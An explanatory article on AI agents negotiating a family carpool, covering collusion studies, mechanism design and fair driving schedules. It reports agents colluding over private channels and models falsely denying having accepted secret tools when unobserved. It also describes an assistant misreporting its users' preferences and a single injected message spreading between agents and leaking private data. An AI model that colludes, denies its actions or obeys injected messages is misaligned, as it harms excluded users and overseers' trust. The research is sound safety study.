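| **Messages show a plot** | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| **Messages look ordinary** | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

Detecting collusion requires checking both the agents' messages and their choices, because agents can collude without showing it in their messages, and an attempt that fails may not show in their choices. Some agents planned to collude but then made choices that didn't help them, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In one test, a plain instruction to maximize the pair's joint score gave the pair a larger advantage than instructions that urged deception.

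### Does a private channel make ordinary agents collude?

The most quoted result in *COLOSSEUM* comes from a test of agents that nobody told to collude. The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel as well as the public one, without hinting at any use for it. They compared each of 19 models with the same model on the same tasks without the private channel. The channel increased the pair's coalition advantage in 11 of the 19 models (57.89%).

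That figure is 11 models out of 19. If the channel had no effect, random variation would push about half of the models above zero. Nineteen coin tosses give 11 or more heads about 32% of the time, so the percentage is no evidence that private channels lead to collusion.

In the better tests reported in the paper's appendix, the private channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 points across the 19 models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. This result is consistent with a modest gain for the pair, no effect or a small loss. The rating of the messages did rise reliably, by 0.51 points on the five-point scale, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion mainly as something agents attempt in their messages.

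Even the messages can be read more innocently. In one example, an agent privately tells another which task it is taking and suggests the other choose a different one to avoid duplicating work. That could easily be ordinary teamwork, but a judge may find it more suspicious because the message is private.

The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. Two agents that exchange extra messages might coordinate better even if everyone could read them. Giving the pair an extra channel that the others can see would help separate the two effects.

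GPT-4.1 mini had shown a large increase at first, so the researchers extended its test from 10 randomized tasks to 50. Across the 50, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers call this result exploratory. They had chosen the model because of its high early score, and those early runs appear to be part of the 50, which would bias the result upwards.

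When the researchers did tell the pair to maximize its joint score, 15 of the 19 models showed a positive change. Chance would produce that many only about 1% of the time. So agents can often favour a partner when told to, but there is little evidence yet that being able to talk privately leads them to do it on their own.

Zeng and Rudzicz put four agents in games where they competed with each other, then offered one of them a secret channel to a partner of its choice and told it that the channel was unfair to the other players. Ten of 12 models accepted every time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused, but they accepted in 100% and 58% of cases, respectively, when the researchers called the channel private but not unfair.

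Four newer models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) always accepted the neutrally described channel when the offer didn't mention an observer. With the warning about unfairness, Opus 5 still always accepted, while the other three accepted in 10% of cases or fewer.

Neighbours have good reasons to talk privately, so accepting a private channel isn't wrong in itself, but how the agents used it is more worrying. In a game about sharing an orchard, the equality of the players' rewards, measured on a scale where 1 is perfectly equal, fell from 0.94 without secret tools to 0.67 with the channel. Those results come from four small 2024 models playing games that reward beating the other players. Families planning a carpool have more to gain from cooperation, but an agent told to get the best time for its own family still has some incentive to compete.

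### False claims about one member

A coalition can also harm someone by misleading the rest of the group. In the meeting task from *COLOSSEUM*, several hostile agents kept repeating that one member would be away all week. For most of the ways the researchers connected the agents, belief in the claim rose roughly in line with the number of agents repeating it. The group's total score changed less. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025.

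In a second version, each hostile agent made its claim about a different person. This did more damage to the total but convinced fewer agents. It worked especially poorly when agents were at most two steps apart in the network, apparently because they could check the claim with others nearby.

*Believed but Not Said* (2026) also studies, in groups of two and ten, how a few agents can mislead a group by repeating a false claim. It compares what agents write in the discussion with the answers they give in private. The difference matters to anyone supervising a group chat, because an agent may act on a claim it never endorsed there.

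A false claim can badly hurt one family while barely changing the total. Suppose ten families are choosing a day for a picnic. Nine of them slightly prefer Sunday, but family 2 can come only on Saturday:

| | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine other families | 10 | 11 |
| Family 2 | 10 | 0 |
| **True total** | **100** | **99** |
| **Total if the group thinks family 2 is away** | **90** | **99** |

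With correct information, the agents choose Saturday. If they believe that family 2 is away all weekend, they choose Sunday. Family 2 then loses all ten of its points, but the group's regret is only one point out of 100 because the other families each gain one.

Such harm is harder to see in the total when the group is larger, because each member's share is smaller. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that supplied the software for Colosseum, had ten agents arrange meetings. They scored 81.8 out of 100, and 81.7 when one of them was hostile. The study concludes that a single hostile agent can misalign the whole system, but a drop of 0.1 is far smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The study doesn't report results for each member, so the attack may have done nothing, or it may have hurt someone without noticeably changing the total.

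The hospital task gives clearer evidence that a coalition can gain while the group's overall result stays normal. One agent, the provisioner, controls supplies that every department needs. When a coalition included the provisioner and aimed to benefit its own members, the group's regret was about the same as with honest agents, at 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the coalition usually did better than the outsiders. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful because they had fewer ways to affect anyone else.

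In the carpool, the agent that collects everybody's numbers and announces the result has similar power. To protect family 2, somebody has to check the total and also compare family 2's result with what it would have received under the honest plan.

### Messages that turn an agent

A hostile message can make an agent work against the family it represents, whereas colluding agents at least serve their own users. Personal agents read emails, group chats and calendar invitations, all of which outsiders can write. *AgentRedBench* (2026) describes how text that arrives through one service can lead an agent to act through another service in ways its user never asked for. It cites a 2025 demonstration by Aim Labs in which a malicious email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without its user doing anything.

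A hostile message can also spread from one agent to another. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents each acted for a person. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and had been running for weeks. They could post in a forum, send private messages, schedule meetings and trade.

In one test, the researchers sent a single message to one agent. The agent disclosed private information about its user's wallet and passed the message to another agent, which did the same. All six agents in the test disclosed private data. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do. By then it had triggered over 100 language model calls, which were charged to the users.

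Two other tests showed problems that a carpool could also have. In one, an outsider got a person's medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact without writing to that person's agent, because another agent asked for the details and passed them on. A stranger could learn about family 2's clinic visits through family 3's agent in the same way, even if neither agent was malicious. In the other test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Some of the agents invented supporting details, and one that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

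These are case studies. Microsoft Research doesn't report how many attempts failed, so "all six" describes one chain of messages, not a success rate. A follow-up post, *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), mentions the message spreading through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives the number as six.

Newer models may resist hostile instructions better in some settings. According to the same post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to them in an earlier simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the network. Because both the models and the tests differed, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to each. Good behaviour by a single agent also doesn't show that a network of such agents will be safe.

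Some agents on the platform became more careful over time. One wrote a popular post about privacy, and others later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research treats this as an early sign of defence but doesn't measure how much it helped.

### Asking the person concerned

The simplest way to check a claim that family 2 is away is to ask family 2. Nakamura and colleagues tested something close to this by giving every agent a record of the target's real availability that could not be altered. Hostile agents kept sending false claims at about the same rate, but the number of cases in which an agent believed them fell from 8 out of 40 to none. With only 40 cases, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as about 7%. The test also guaranteed that the record was correct.

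A shared record also reduces privacy, because everyone can see when family 2 is busy. A direct question reveals less. Family 1's agent can ask, "Are you really away this weekend?" and family 2's agent can answer no without showing the family's calendar.

The agent has to ask the right party, though. On Microsoft's platform, one person controlled three agents that vouched for each other, and many agents that tried to verify a request by asking them then disclosed private information. Others refused, including one that wrote, "a chorus is not a credential." The carpool parents can avoid this problem by exchanging their agents' addresses in person. They can also agree that no plan is final until all three families have confirmed it, including any family that is supposedly away.

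### Making side deals visible

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether openness helps by telling pairs of GPT-5.4 Mini agents to collude and having another copy of the model read their private channel. Whenever this monitor found the two dividing up tasks between themselves, it told the whole group. Across 40 paired runs, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The reduction was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain (interval 0.7 to 6.1 points).

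This monitor flagged any private agreement about who would do what, whether or not it hurt anybody. It would report two neighbours who agree to share the walk to the pickup point, just as it would report two who conspire against family 2. Reading every private message would also expose much that has nothing to do with the carpool.

The families could require less disclosure. If two of them made a deal that affected the plan, their agents would tell the third its terms but would not have to share the conversation that led to it. Family 2 would learn that family 1 is doing family 3's driving in exchange for a 7:30 start, and could make a better offer. This relies on the agents to disclose their deals, and no software can monitor deals that parents make in person.

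Asking an agent afterwards whether it made a deal is a poor substitute for checking a log. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models whether they had accepted a secret tool. When Claude Sonnet 5 thought that the questioner could see only its answer, it denied having accepted in every case, even when nothing was at stake. The two OpenAI models falsely denied it in some cases, and Claude Opus 5 never did. False denials almost disappeared when the agents knew that the questioner could check the record. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair tools, so its denials don't show that it was hiding an unfair advantage.

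### Limiting what one agent can do

The hospital results suggest that agents controlling something everybody needs require the closest monitoring. Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for such agents, but tested neither. In the carpool, the families could take turns collecting the numbers, and a second agent could repeat the addition. Repeating the addition works only if the second agent receives the numbers directly from each family, because otherwise the first agent could alter them before passing them on. It also lets another family see everyone's valuations.

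To contain messages that spread between agents, Microsoft Research proposes limiting how often and how far agents can forward them, recording where each message came from, and giving people a reliable way to step in. It also recommends training models to treat messages from other agents as untrusted. The tests directly support only the limits, since a cap on the agents' activity eventually stopped the circulating message. A much lower cap would have stopped it sooner but might have interrupted honest negotiations that need many messages.

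Carpool agents have little need to forward anything. The families could let each agent contact only the other two families' agents, and send only proposed times, scores and acceptances while it handles their messages. A hostile sentence might still influence the scores an agent sends, but the agent couldn't pass on the sentence or a wallet balance. The families would give up free conversation, which sometimes leads to a better plan, so they might have a parent approve anything outside the fixed format. Even then, families 1 and 3 could agree beforehand on which scores to send.

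## Can the rules make honest reporting the best policy?

A family can sway the group's choice on its own by reporting false scores. Suppose the three carpool families score each time from 0 to 10 and choose the one with the highest total. If they honestly report the valuations in the original table, the totals are 12 for 7:30, 15 for 7:45 and 11 for 8:00, so the car leaves at 7:45. But if family 1 reports 0 for 7:45 instead of 4, the totals become 12, 11 and 11. The car then leaves at 7:30, a time family 1 values at 10 rather than 4.

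Family 2 might expect this and report 10 for 7:45 instead of 6, which would bring that total back up to 15. Each agent would then be guessing how much the others exaggerate, and the scores would no longer show what anybody wants. Under a *strategyproof* mechanism, no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, so an agent only has to find out what its family wants and report it.

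### Why most voting rules reward some lie

Families can gain by lying in votes, just as they can with scores. Suppose each family votes for one time, and the earliest time wins a tie. If all three vote for their favourites, each time gets one vote and 7:30 wins. But if family 3 votes for 7:45 instead of 8:00, then 7:45 wins by two votes to one, and family 3 gets 5 points instead of 2. This lie also helps the group, but other lies may not.

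In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that no cleverer voting rule can rule out such cases. Their theorem covers every rule that turns people's rankings into a single choice and meets four conditions:

- at least three options can win;
- people may rank the options in any order;
- chance plays no part;
- no one person always gets their favourite.

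Under any such rule, there is some set of rankings for which somebody does better by misreporting. Gibbard also proved, more generally, that if a rule uses scores or other kinds of report and meets the same conditions, a person's best report sometimes depends on what the others report.

The theorem guarantees that such a case exists, but such cases may be rare. To exploit one, a family must have a good idea of how the others will vote. Busy parents rarely work this out, but an agent that has just discussed the plan with its neighbours could easily try all six possible rankings of three proposed times.

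Dropping one of the conditions makes a strategyproof rule possible, though the simplest such rules have drawbacks. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less can only help it win. But somebody has to choose the two options and may leave out the best, as in the earlier vote between 7:30 and 8:00. The group could also draw a family at random and let it decide. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the average total would be (12 + 15 + 11) / 3, or about 12.7 points.

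Two better solutions use things the theorem leaves out. One relies on the natural order of pickup times, and the other has families pay for the trouble they cause.

### Choosing the middle time

Each carpool family has one favourite time and likes the others less the further they are from it. Family 1's values fall from 10 at 7:30 to 4 and then 0 as the time gets later, family 3's fall from 8:00 as it gets earlier, and family 2's fall on both sides of 7:45. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. When everyone has them, the group can ask each family for only its favourite time and choose the median, or middle, one. Here the favourites are 7:30, 7:45 and 8:00, so the median is 7:45.

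No family can gain by lying. Family 1 would like an earlier start, but its favourite is already earlier than the median, so asking for 7:00 or even 5:00 would still leave 7:45 in the middle. It can change the result only by naming a time after 7:45, which would make the start later. Likewise, family 3 would like a later start but could only make it earlier. Family 2 already has its favourite.

Taking the average instead of the median would remove this protection. The average of the three favourites is also 7:45, but family 1 could pull it down to 7:30 by asking for 6:45.

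Under the median rule, each family also answers only one question and keeps the strength of its preferences private. But ignoring that strength can lead to a worse plan. If family 1 valued 7:30 at 20 instead of 10, that time would have the highest total, 22, but the median would still be 7:45.

The guarantee also fails when somebody's preferences have two peaks. Suppose the parent in family 1 has a daily phone call at 7:45, so the family values 7:30 at 10 points, 7:45 at 0 and 8:00 at 6. If the family honestly names 7:30, the group chooses 7:45 and the family gets 0 points. If it pretends to prefer 8:00, the median moves to 8:00 and it gets 6.

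Many choices, such as restaurants, have no natural order. When a plan has several parts, such as a pickup time and a number of days per week, the group can take a separate median for each part only if a family's preference for one part doesn't depend on the other.

### Paying for the loss you cause

The *Clarke payment rule*, named after the economist Edward Clarke, takes the strength of preferences into account but charges for it. Each family reports a number for every time, and the group chooses the time with the highest total, t\*. Each family then pays the loss that its presence causes the others:

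payment of family i = (the others' best total without family i) − (the others' total at t\*)

With honest reports, t\* is 7:45 and the payments are:

| | Others' best total without this family | Others' total at 7:45 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Family 2 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Family 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Family 2 pays because without it the other two would have chosen 7:30, which gives them 12 points together instead of 9.

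If family 1 reports 15 for 7:30 instead of 10, the total for 7:30 rises to 17 and that time wins. The other two families then get only 2 points instead of 11, so family 1 pays the difference of 9. That leaves it with 10 − 9 = 1 point, compared with 4 if it had been honest. It would also pay 9 if it reported 100, because a family's report affects which time wins but not how much the family has to pay for that time.

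This works for any valuations. After its payment, family i is left with its own value for the chosen time, plus the others' reported total for that time, minus an amount it can't influence. So it wants the group to choose the time with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' reports. The rule chooses that time if family i reports honestly.

The families can't simply share out the payments afterwards. Suppose each payment is split equally between the other two families, so family 1 receives 1.5 of family 2's 3 points. Family 1 could then report 12 points for 7:30 instead of 10. The group would still choose 7:45, but family 2 would pay 5 points and family 3 would pay 2. Family 1's share would rise from 1.5 points to 3.5, so it would again gain by lying.

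The economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that if a rule always chooses the option with the highest total and makes honesty the best policy for all possible valuations, its payments can't always add up to zero. Some of the money has to leave the group. It could go to a charity, for instance, as long as none of the families would lie to support it. A refund gives a family no reason to lie if it depends only on what the others reported, but such refunds can't always return all the money.

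In the carpool, the payments are large enough to cancel the benefit of choosing 7:45 over 7:30. The families gain 15 points from 7:45 but give up 3, which leaves them with the same 12 points they would have had at 7:30 with no payments. The median rule also gives them 7:45 and lets them keep all 15 points, as long as their preferences are single-peaked.

Friends may also refuse to pay. The rule charges family 2 for having ordinary preferences and reporting them honestly, while family 1, whose wishes differ most from the group's choice, pays nothing. Payments in real money would give richer families an advantage, and a bill after every plan could make a favour between neighbours feel like a purchase.

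Points are less awkward than money. *Stable Invitations* (Lee and Shoham, 2014) describes earlier meeting schedulers by Ephrati and colleagues in which people bid points under extensions of this rule. But like the convenience points in DSM, these points only matter to a family that expects to need them later.

Clarke payments protect the group only from families that lie alone. Suppose family 3 reports 8 for 7:45 instead of 5. The reported total for 7:45 from everyone except family 2 then rises from 9 to 12, so family 2's payment falls from 3 to 0. The lie costs family 3 nothing, and family 2 could lie to reduce family 3's payment in return.

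Two families can even control the choice by coordinating their reports. If families 1 and 3 both report 100 for 7:30, it wins easily. Neither pays anything, because the other's report of 100 would have been enough for 7:30 to win. If family 1 then does some of family 3's driving, both gain and family 2 is left worse off, as in the earlier example of collusion. The median rule has the same weakness, since family 3 could name 7:30 as its favourite in exchange for family 1 doing some of its driving.

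### Deciding who comes as well as when

Sometimes the group also has to decide who will take part. Lee and Shoham study an organizer who chooses whom to invite to an event when people care how many others will be there. They call an invitation *stable* if everyone invited wants to come and nobody left out would want to join. They prove that no strategyproof rule always finds a stable invitation when one exists.

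Their proof needs only two people. Suppose a grandmother offers lifts to swimming lessons, and families A and B each want a lift only if no other family comes along. The two stable choices are to invite A alone or B alone. If the rule picks A, B can claim that it wouldn't mind company. If that were true, inviting only A would leave B wanting to join, and inviting both would make A unwilling to come. The only stable choice left would be B alone, so the rule has to switch to B. If the rule had picked B first, A could have told the same lie. A lottery between the two doesn't help, because either family could still lie to guarantee itself the lift.

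The conflict disappears when everyone agrees that more guests are better. Each person states the smallest party they would attend, counting themselves, and the organizer invites the largest group in which everyone's minimum is met. If four people state minimums of 2, 2, 3 and 5, the organizer invites the first three. The fourth person could get invited by claiming a minimum of 4, but the party would have four people when they wanted at least five. Overstating a minimum doesn't help either, because it can only make the party smaller or leave the person out.

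But if the organizer must also choose between two possible times, Lee and Shoham report that honesty can't be guaranteed even among people who all want a bigger party. Someone can then block a time by exaggerating the minimum group size they would accept. Suppose two families would meet on either day of the weekend, but only if both come. One prefers Saturday and the other Sunday. If the organizer would choose Saturday, the second family can say that it would come on Saturday only if there were three families. The largest possible group is then on Sunday, the day the second family prefers.

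A carpool whose members can drop out has the same problem. The proof that honesty is the best policy under the median rule assumes that families accept the result. If the group rules out times that families call impossible, family 1 may gain by falsely calling 7:45 impossible. Lee and Shoham also give an efficient method for checking whether someone who knows everyone else's preferences could gain by lying, so an agent that had learned those preferences could use it.

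### When one assistant reports for several families

Under a strategyproof rule, a family can't gain by lying about its own preferences, but several families may use the same company's assistant. *Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* (Babaioff, Feldman and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies what happens when intermediaries report on behalf of several people. Each person has a favourite point on a line, such as a pickup time, and wants the group's choice to be as close to it as possible. Each intermediary has no interests of its own and tries to minimize the total distance between the group's choice and the favourite points of the people it represents.

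When the intermediaries report preferences honestly, the median minimizes the total distance between the chosen time and the times everyone wants. But an intermediary can sometimes get a better result for its own users by lying. Suppose company X's assistant serves three families, two that want 7:30 and one that wants 8:00, while company Y's assistant serves two families that both want 8:00. The median is 8:00, which puts company X's families a total of 60 minutes from the times they want. If X's assistant claims that all three want 7:30, the median moves to 7:30 and that total falls to 30 minutes.

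The assistant's lie about one of its families makes its families better off as a group. But it raises the total for all five families from 60 minutes to 90, and three of them leave half an hour earlier than they wanted.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that no rule can make honesty the best policy for both people and their intermediaries in all circumstances while keeping the result within any fixed multiple of the best total. This is because the best report for each depends on what the other does. If a family swaps 7:30 and 8:00 in its report, its assistant does best to swap them back, and if the assistant is going to swap them, the family does best to swap them first.

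They therefore settle for a weaker guarantee that honesty is best for families if their assistant is honest, and for an assistant if its families are honest. One rule that achieves this replaces each family's favourite with the median favourite among the families using the same assistant, then takes the median across all families. The assistant no longer has a reason to lie about the third family, because the rule already ignores that family's wishes.

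The total distance can then be up to three times the smallest possible, and no rule without randomness can guarantee much better. Suppose 41 families are choosing a time for a school bus. Company X serves 21 of them, of whom 11 want 7:30 and 10 want 8:00. Company Y serves the other 20, who all want 8:00. The rule counts all of company X's families as wanting 7:30, so the bus leaves at 7:30 even though 30 of the 41 families want 8:00. The total distance is 30 × 30 = 900 minutes, about 2.7 times the 11 × 30 = 330 minutes it would be if the bus left at 8:00. Choosing at random from the middle half of the list lowers the worst case to about twice the smallest possible total, but families may not want their bus time chosen at random.

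If one company's assistant serves several families, a strategyproof rule may not protect the group. Even a loyal assistant could misreport, and one that earns commissions might have other reasons to do so. Clarke payments would be especially vulnerable, because an assistant for families 1 and 3 could send both scores of 100 itself, without the two families having to trust each other.

These results depend on the intermediary being able to alter the reports. Babaioff and colleagues exclude cases where people can send messages that the intermediary can't change. A few families can easily arrange to send such messages. The assistants can help their families decide, and each parent can then send a favourite time directly to the group chat. This also stops an assistant from misreporting a family's wishes by mistake.

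### What people do in scheduling polls

The best evidence on how real people report their availability comes from Doodle, a website where an organizer lists possible times and participants mark the ones that suit them. Choosing the time with the most marks is *approval voting*, which isn't strategyproof. In the carpool, 7:45 is worth something to all three families, and each of the other two times is worth something to only two. If every family marks every time it would gain from, 7:45 wins by three marks to two. But if family 1 marks only its favourite, 7:30, all three times get two marks, and 7:30 wins if ties go to the earliest time.

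In *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015) analysed American polls from July to September 2011. Participants could see earlier responses in 345,297 open polls but not in 7,390 hidden ones. On average, people marked 53% of the times in open polls and 39% in hidden polls.

The additional marks were mostly for very popular or very unpopular times. In polls with at least 11 participants, the eleventh was more likely to approve a time that nearly everyone or almost no one had approved if the poll was open. Whether the poll was open made little difference for times that four or five of the first ten people had approved.

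It makes sense to mark popular times, since people may want a meeting that most of the group can attend. The unpopular times are more surprising. The table shows how often an eleventh participant who had approved a time that suited all ten others also approved less popular times:

| Earlier participants who approved the time | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 of 10 | 20% | 9% |
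| 5 of 10 | 51% | 66% |

Zou and colleagues think that voters in open polls, where others can see their names and answers, want to look flexible, so they mark some inconvenient times that are very unlikely to win. Marking an inconvenient time with moderate support is riskier, because one more mark might help it win. In simulations, voters who followed this rule produced the same pattern as the open polls, while a standard model of strategic voters did not.

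This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers couldn't see anyone's calendar. Organizers also chose whether to hide the responses, so hidden and open polls may have been for different kinds of meetings. The pattern held when the researchers compared polls of the same size, but those polls could still have had different purposes.

If the explanation is right, making votes public encourages people to overstate their availability, whereas a selfish voter would understate it. Either kind of misreporting can mislead an organizer. If nobody else marks a better time, the group could end up with one that several people marked only to be polite.

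Doodle still offers hidden polls, in which only the organizer can see all the responses (Schellenberg, 2021, *Hide the details*, a company article updated in November 2026). Participants who can't see each other's responses have less reason to mark times just to look polite, and late voters find it harder to work out which false answer would help them. But participants also can't see which time is becoming popular, so they don't know when to make an effort to attend. Agents could get some of the benefits of both hidden and open polls by sending hidden reports first and then asking their families about the leading time.

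### Do language-model agents report honestly?

An agent may misreport even when honesty is its best policy, as people often do. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with human participants from an earlier experiment. The agents acted for simulated applicants competing for five places, such as nursery places, under a rule called deferred acceptance:

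1. Each applicant applies to their first choice.
2. Each nursery provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and nurseries may replace an applicant they were keeping with one they rank higher.
4. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

Applicants can't gain by misreporting, because being rejected by one nursery doesn't hurt their chances at the next. Even so, only about 55% of the human participants reported their true ranking, compared with 95% for the models in markets with the same preferences.

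The models' honesty depended on the rule. They often misreported under the "Boston" rule, in which nurseries give out places permanently in each round. Applicants who use their first choice on a popular nursery and miss out can lose places elsewhere, so lying can help them. The models also misreported under top trading cycles, a rule in which applicants in effect exchange their priorities. That rule is strategyproof, meaning that lying can't help an applicant, yet Gemini's rate of truthful reporting was mostly between 70% and 90%. The models therefore seem to respond to incentives but sometimes misunderstand them.

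A model that votes honestly when lying would get it a better result may have chosen not to lie, or may have failed to recognize that lying would help. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a test that could help distinguish these explanations. Software calculates the result of every ballot the model could have cast, and the model receives instructions to vote sincerely in some runs and strategically in others.

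Auctions provide a closer test of Clarke payments. When there is one item for sale, the Clarke rule makes the highest bidder pay the second-highest bid, since that is how much the next bidder loses by not getting the item. Bidding your true value is then the best policy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four older models in such auctions with three simulated bidders, who valued the item at up to $49. They also tried a version in which the price rises steadily and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The table shows the average difference between a model's bid and the true value:

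| Model | Sealed bids | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The models often wrote that they would bid just below the item's value to keep a profit. That is a mistake here, though it makes sense when winners pay their own bid. A bidder who values an item at $30 but offers $25 loses to someone who offers $27, and so misses the chance to buy it for $27.

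The rising price helped because it is easy to see that you should stay in while the price is below your value. Explaining in the instructions that a bid determines whether you win but not what you pay also helped, reducing the average distance between a sealed bid and the bidder's true value from $3.20 to $1.95. Telling the models to think about how their opponents might bid increased it from $3.16 to $3.93.

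Newer models made far fewer mistakes. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of three cents under the standard description. But when Zhu and colleagues described the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It had often worked out the best bid for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bid. Gemini's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

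A good result doesn't show that the reports were honest. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a similar auction in which an item was worth 90 to one bidder and 65 to the next. Llama 4 Scout bid 90 in all 30 trials, but the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The right bidder still won every time, because even 75 was above 65. In the carpool, where an error of four points can change the pickup time, errors as large as these could lead to the wrong plan.

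Without a rule that rewards honesty, agents may slant what they report. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put eight models in the role of an adviser who knows the truth but wants the listener to choose a somewhat higher number. By default, the models added their own bias to the true number. An agent whose family wanted the car to leave ten minutes later than everyone else did would likewise report "7:55" instead of "7:45". A listener who knows the bias can subtract it, but neighbours usually don't know it.

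*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more basic objection to Clarke payments, which assume that each participant has one fixed valuation, while a language model's stated preferences can change with the wording of its prompt. The paper concludes that under any payment scheme, some prompts would make truthful reporting the worse choice. That is a serious problem for an agent with its own preferences, but a personal agent reports its family's valuation, which doesn't change when someone rewords the agent's instructions. If the agent is unsure about a number, the family still does best on average when the agent reports its best estimate. A prompt that changes the estimate makes the agent less accurate, but it doesn't give the family a reason to lie.

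Before relying on a rule, families can check for such errors by giving each agent made-up valuations and the exact wording of the rule, then seeing whether the agent reports them unchanged. They should repeat the check when a company updates its model or somebody rewrites the rule.

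## How can driving turns and shared costs be divided fairly?

Once the families have agreed on a pickup time, they still have to decide who drives. Honest reports don't settle that, and over a school year a family may care more about how often it drives than about leaving 15 minutes earlier.

### Keeping a balance of drives

Families could take turns driving if they all rode every day, but children fall ill, stay late or go to a grandparent. Fagin and Williams (1983) described a rule for this in *A Fair Carpool Scheduling Algorithm*, which they had developed in their own carpool. On a day with k riders, including the driver, each rider owes 1/k of a drive, and the driver gets credit for one whole drive. Each morning, the rider who owes the most drives.

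Take a carpool of four families, A to D, who all start at zero. The table shows how much each family owes at the end of each day:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: all ride, A drives | −3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday: A and B ride, B drives | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Wednesday: A, B and C ride, C drives | 1/12 | 1/12 | −5/12 | 1/4 |

A negative balance means the others owe that family. The balances always sum to zero, because each day's debts add up to the one drive somebody did. If all four ride on Thursday, D drives.

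The share of 1/k is what each rider would pay if the group hired a driver for a fixed fee. *On Fairness in the Carpool Problem* (Naor, 2004) gives a second argument for it, which is that no other division meets four requirements: the shares add up to the number of days, families with identical attendance have identical shares, a family that never rides has no share, and the shares for two periods add up to the share for the combined period. The last requirement means that each day can be judged alone. On a single day, the absent families owe nothing and the riders must owe the same, so each of the k riders owes 1/k.

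Naor had also heard of a carpool in which each passenger owed the driver 1/(k − 1) of a drive and the driver owed nothing. Over the same three days, A would owe 1/2 of a drive and D 1/3, so A would drive on Thursday. The difference comes mainly from Tuesday, when A and B were alone in the car, because A owes B a whole drive for that day under this rule but half a drive under Fagin and Williams's. Families could reasonably choose either rule, so they should agree on one before their agents start tracking turns.

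### How far the balances can drift

Absences can leave one family ahead of the others, but Fagin and Williams proved that the imbalance has a limit, however long the carpool lasts. Their limit grew exponentially with the number of people. In *Fairness in Scheduling*, Ajtai, Aspnes and colleagues (1997) lowered it to (n − 1)/2 drives for n people, regardless of who rides on which days. That is one drive for three families and one and a half for four.

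No rule can do much better if it must pick each day's driver without knowing who will ride later. With three people in each car, the imbalance reaches at least (n − 1)/3 in the worst case. But if the group knows everyone's attendance in advance, it can always keep each person within one drive of their fair share. If two people chosen at random ride each day, the expected imbalance grows very slowly, like log log n.

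Later results mostly concern cars with two people. Let gᵢ be the number of times person i has driven minus the number of times they have been the passenger. Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Cube-Root Phenomenon in Online Carpooling*, worked out how quickly the largest gap can grow in a big group under Fagin and Williams's rule:

1. When two people with equal gaps share a ride, the sum of everyone's g² rises by 2. For example, two zeros become 1 and −1.
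2. When their gaps differ, the person who has driven less drives, and the sum doesn't rise. After T rides it is therefore at most 2T.
3. For one person's gap to reach D, roughly D people must at some earlier point have had gaps averaging roughly D. Their squares then add up to about D × D² = D³.
4. So D³ can't be much larger than T, and D grows no faster than the cube root of T.

This limit therefore only doubles when the number of rides grows eightfold, and it stops growing once it reaches about n. Ajtai and colleagues had already shown that for every rule that makes no random choices, some sequence of rides forces a gap of this order.

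Choosing drivers randomly helps if nobody changes their attendance in response to who has driven. Under that assumption, Lei (2026) proved in *Online carpooling against an oblivious adversary* that a randomized rule can keep the largest gap to the order of (log T)^(1/3). This settled a conjecture, but the theorem's limit is never below 300, which is too high to be useful to four families.

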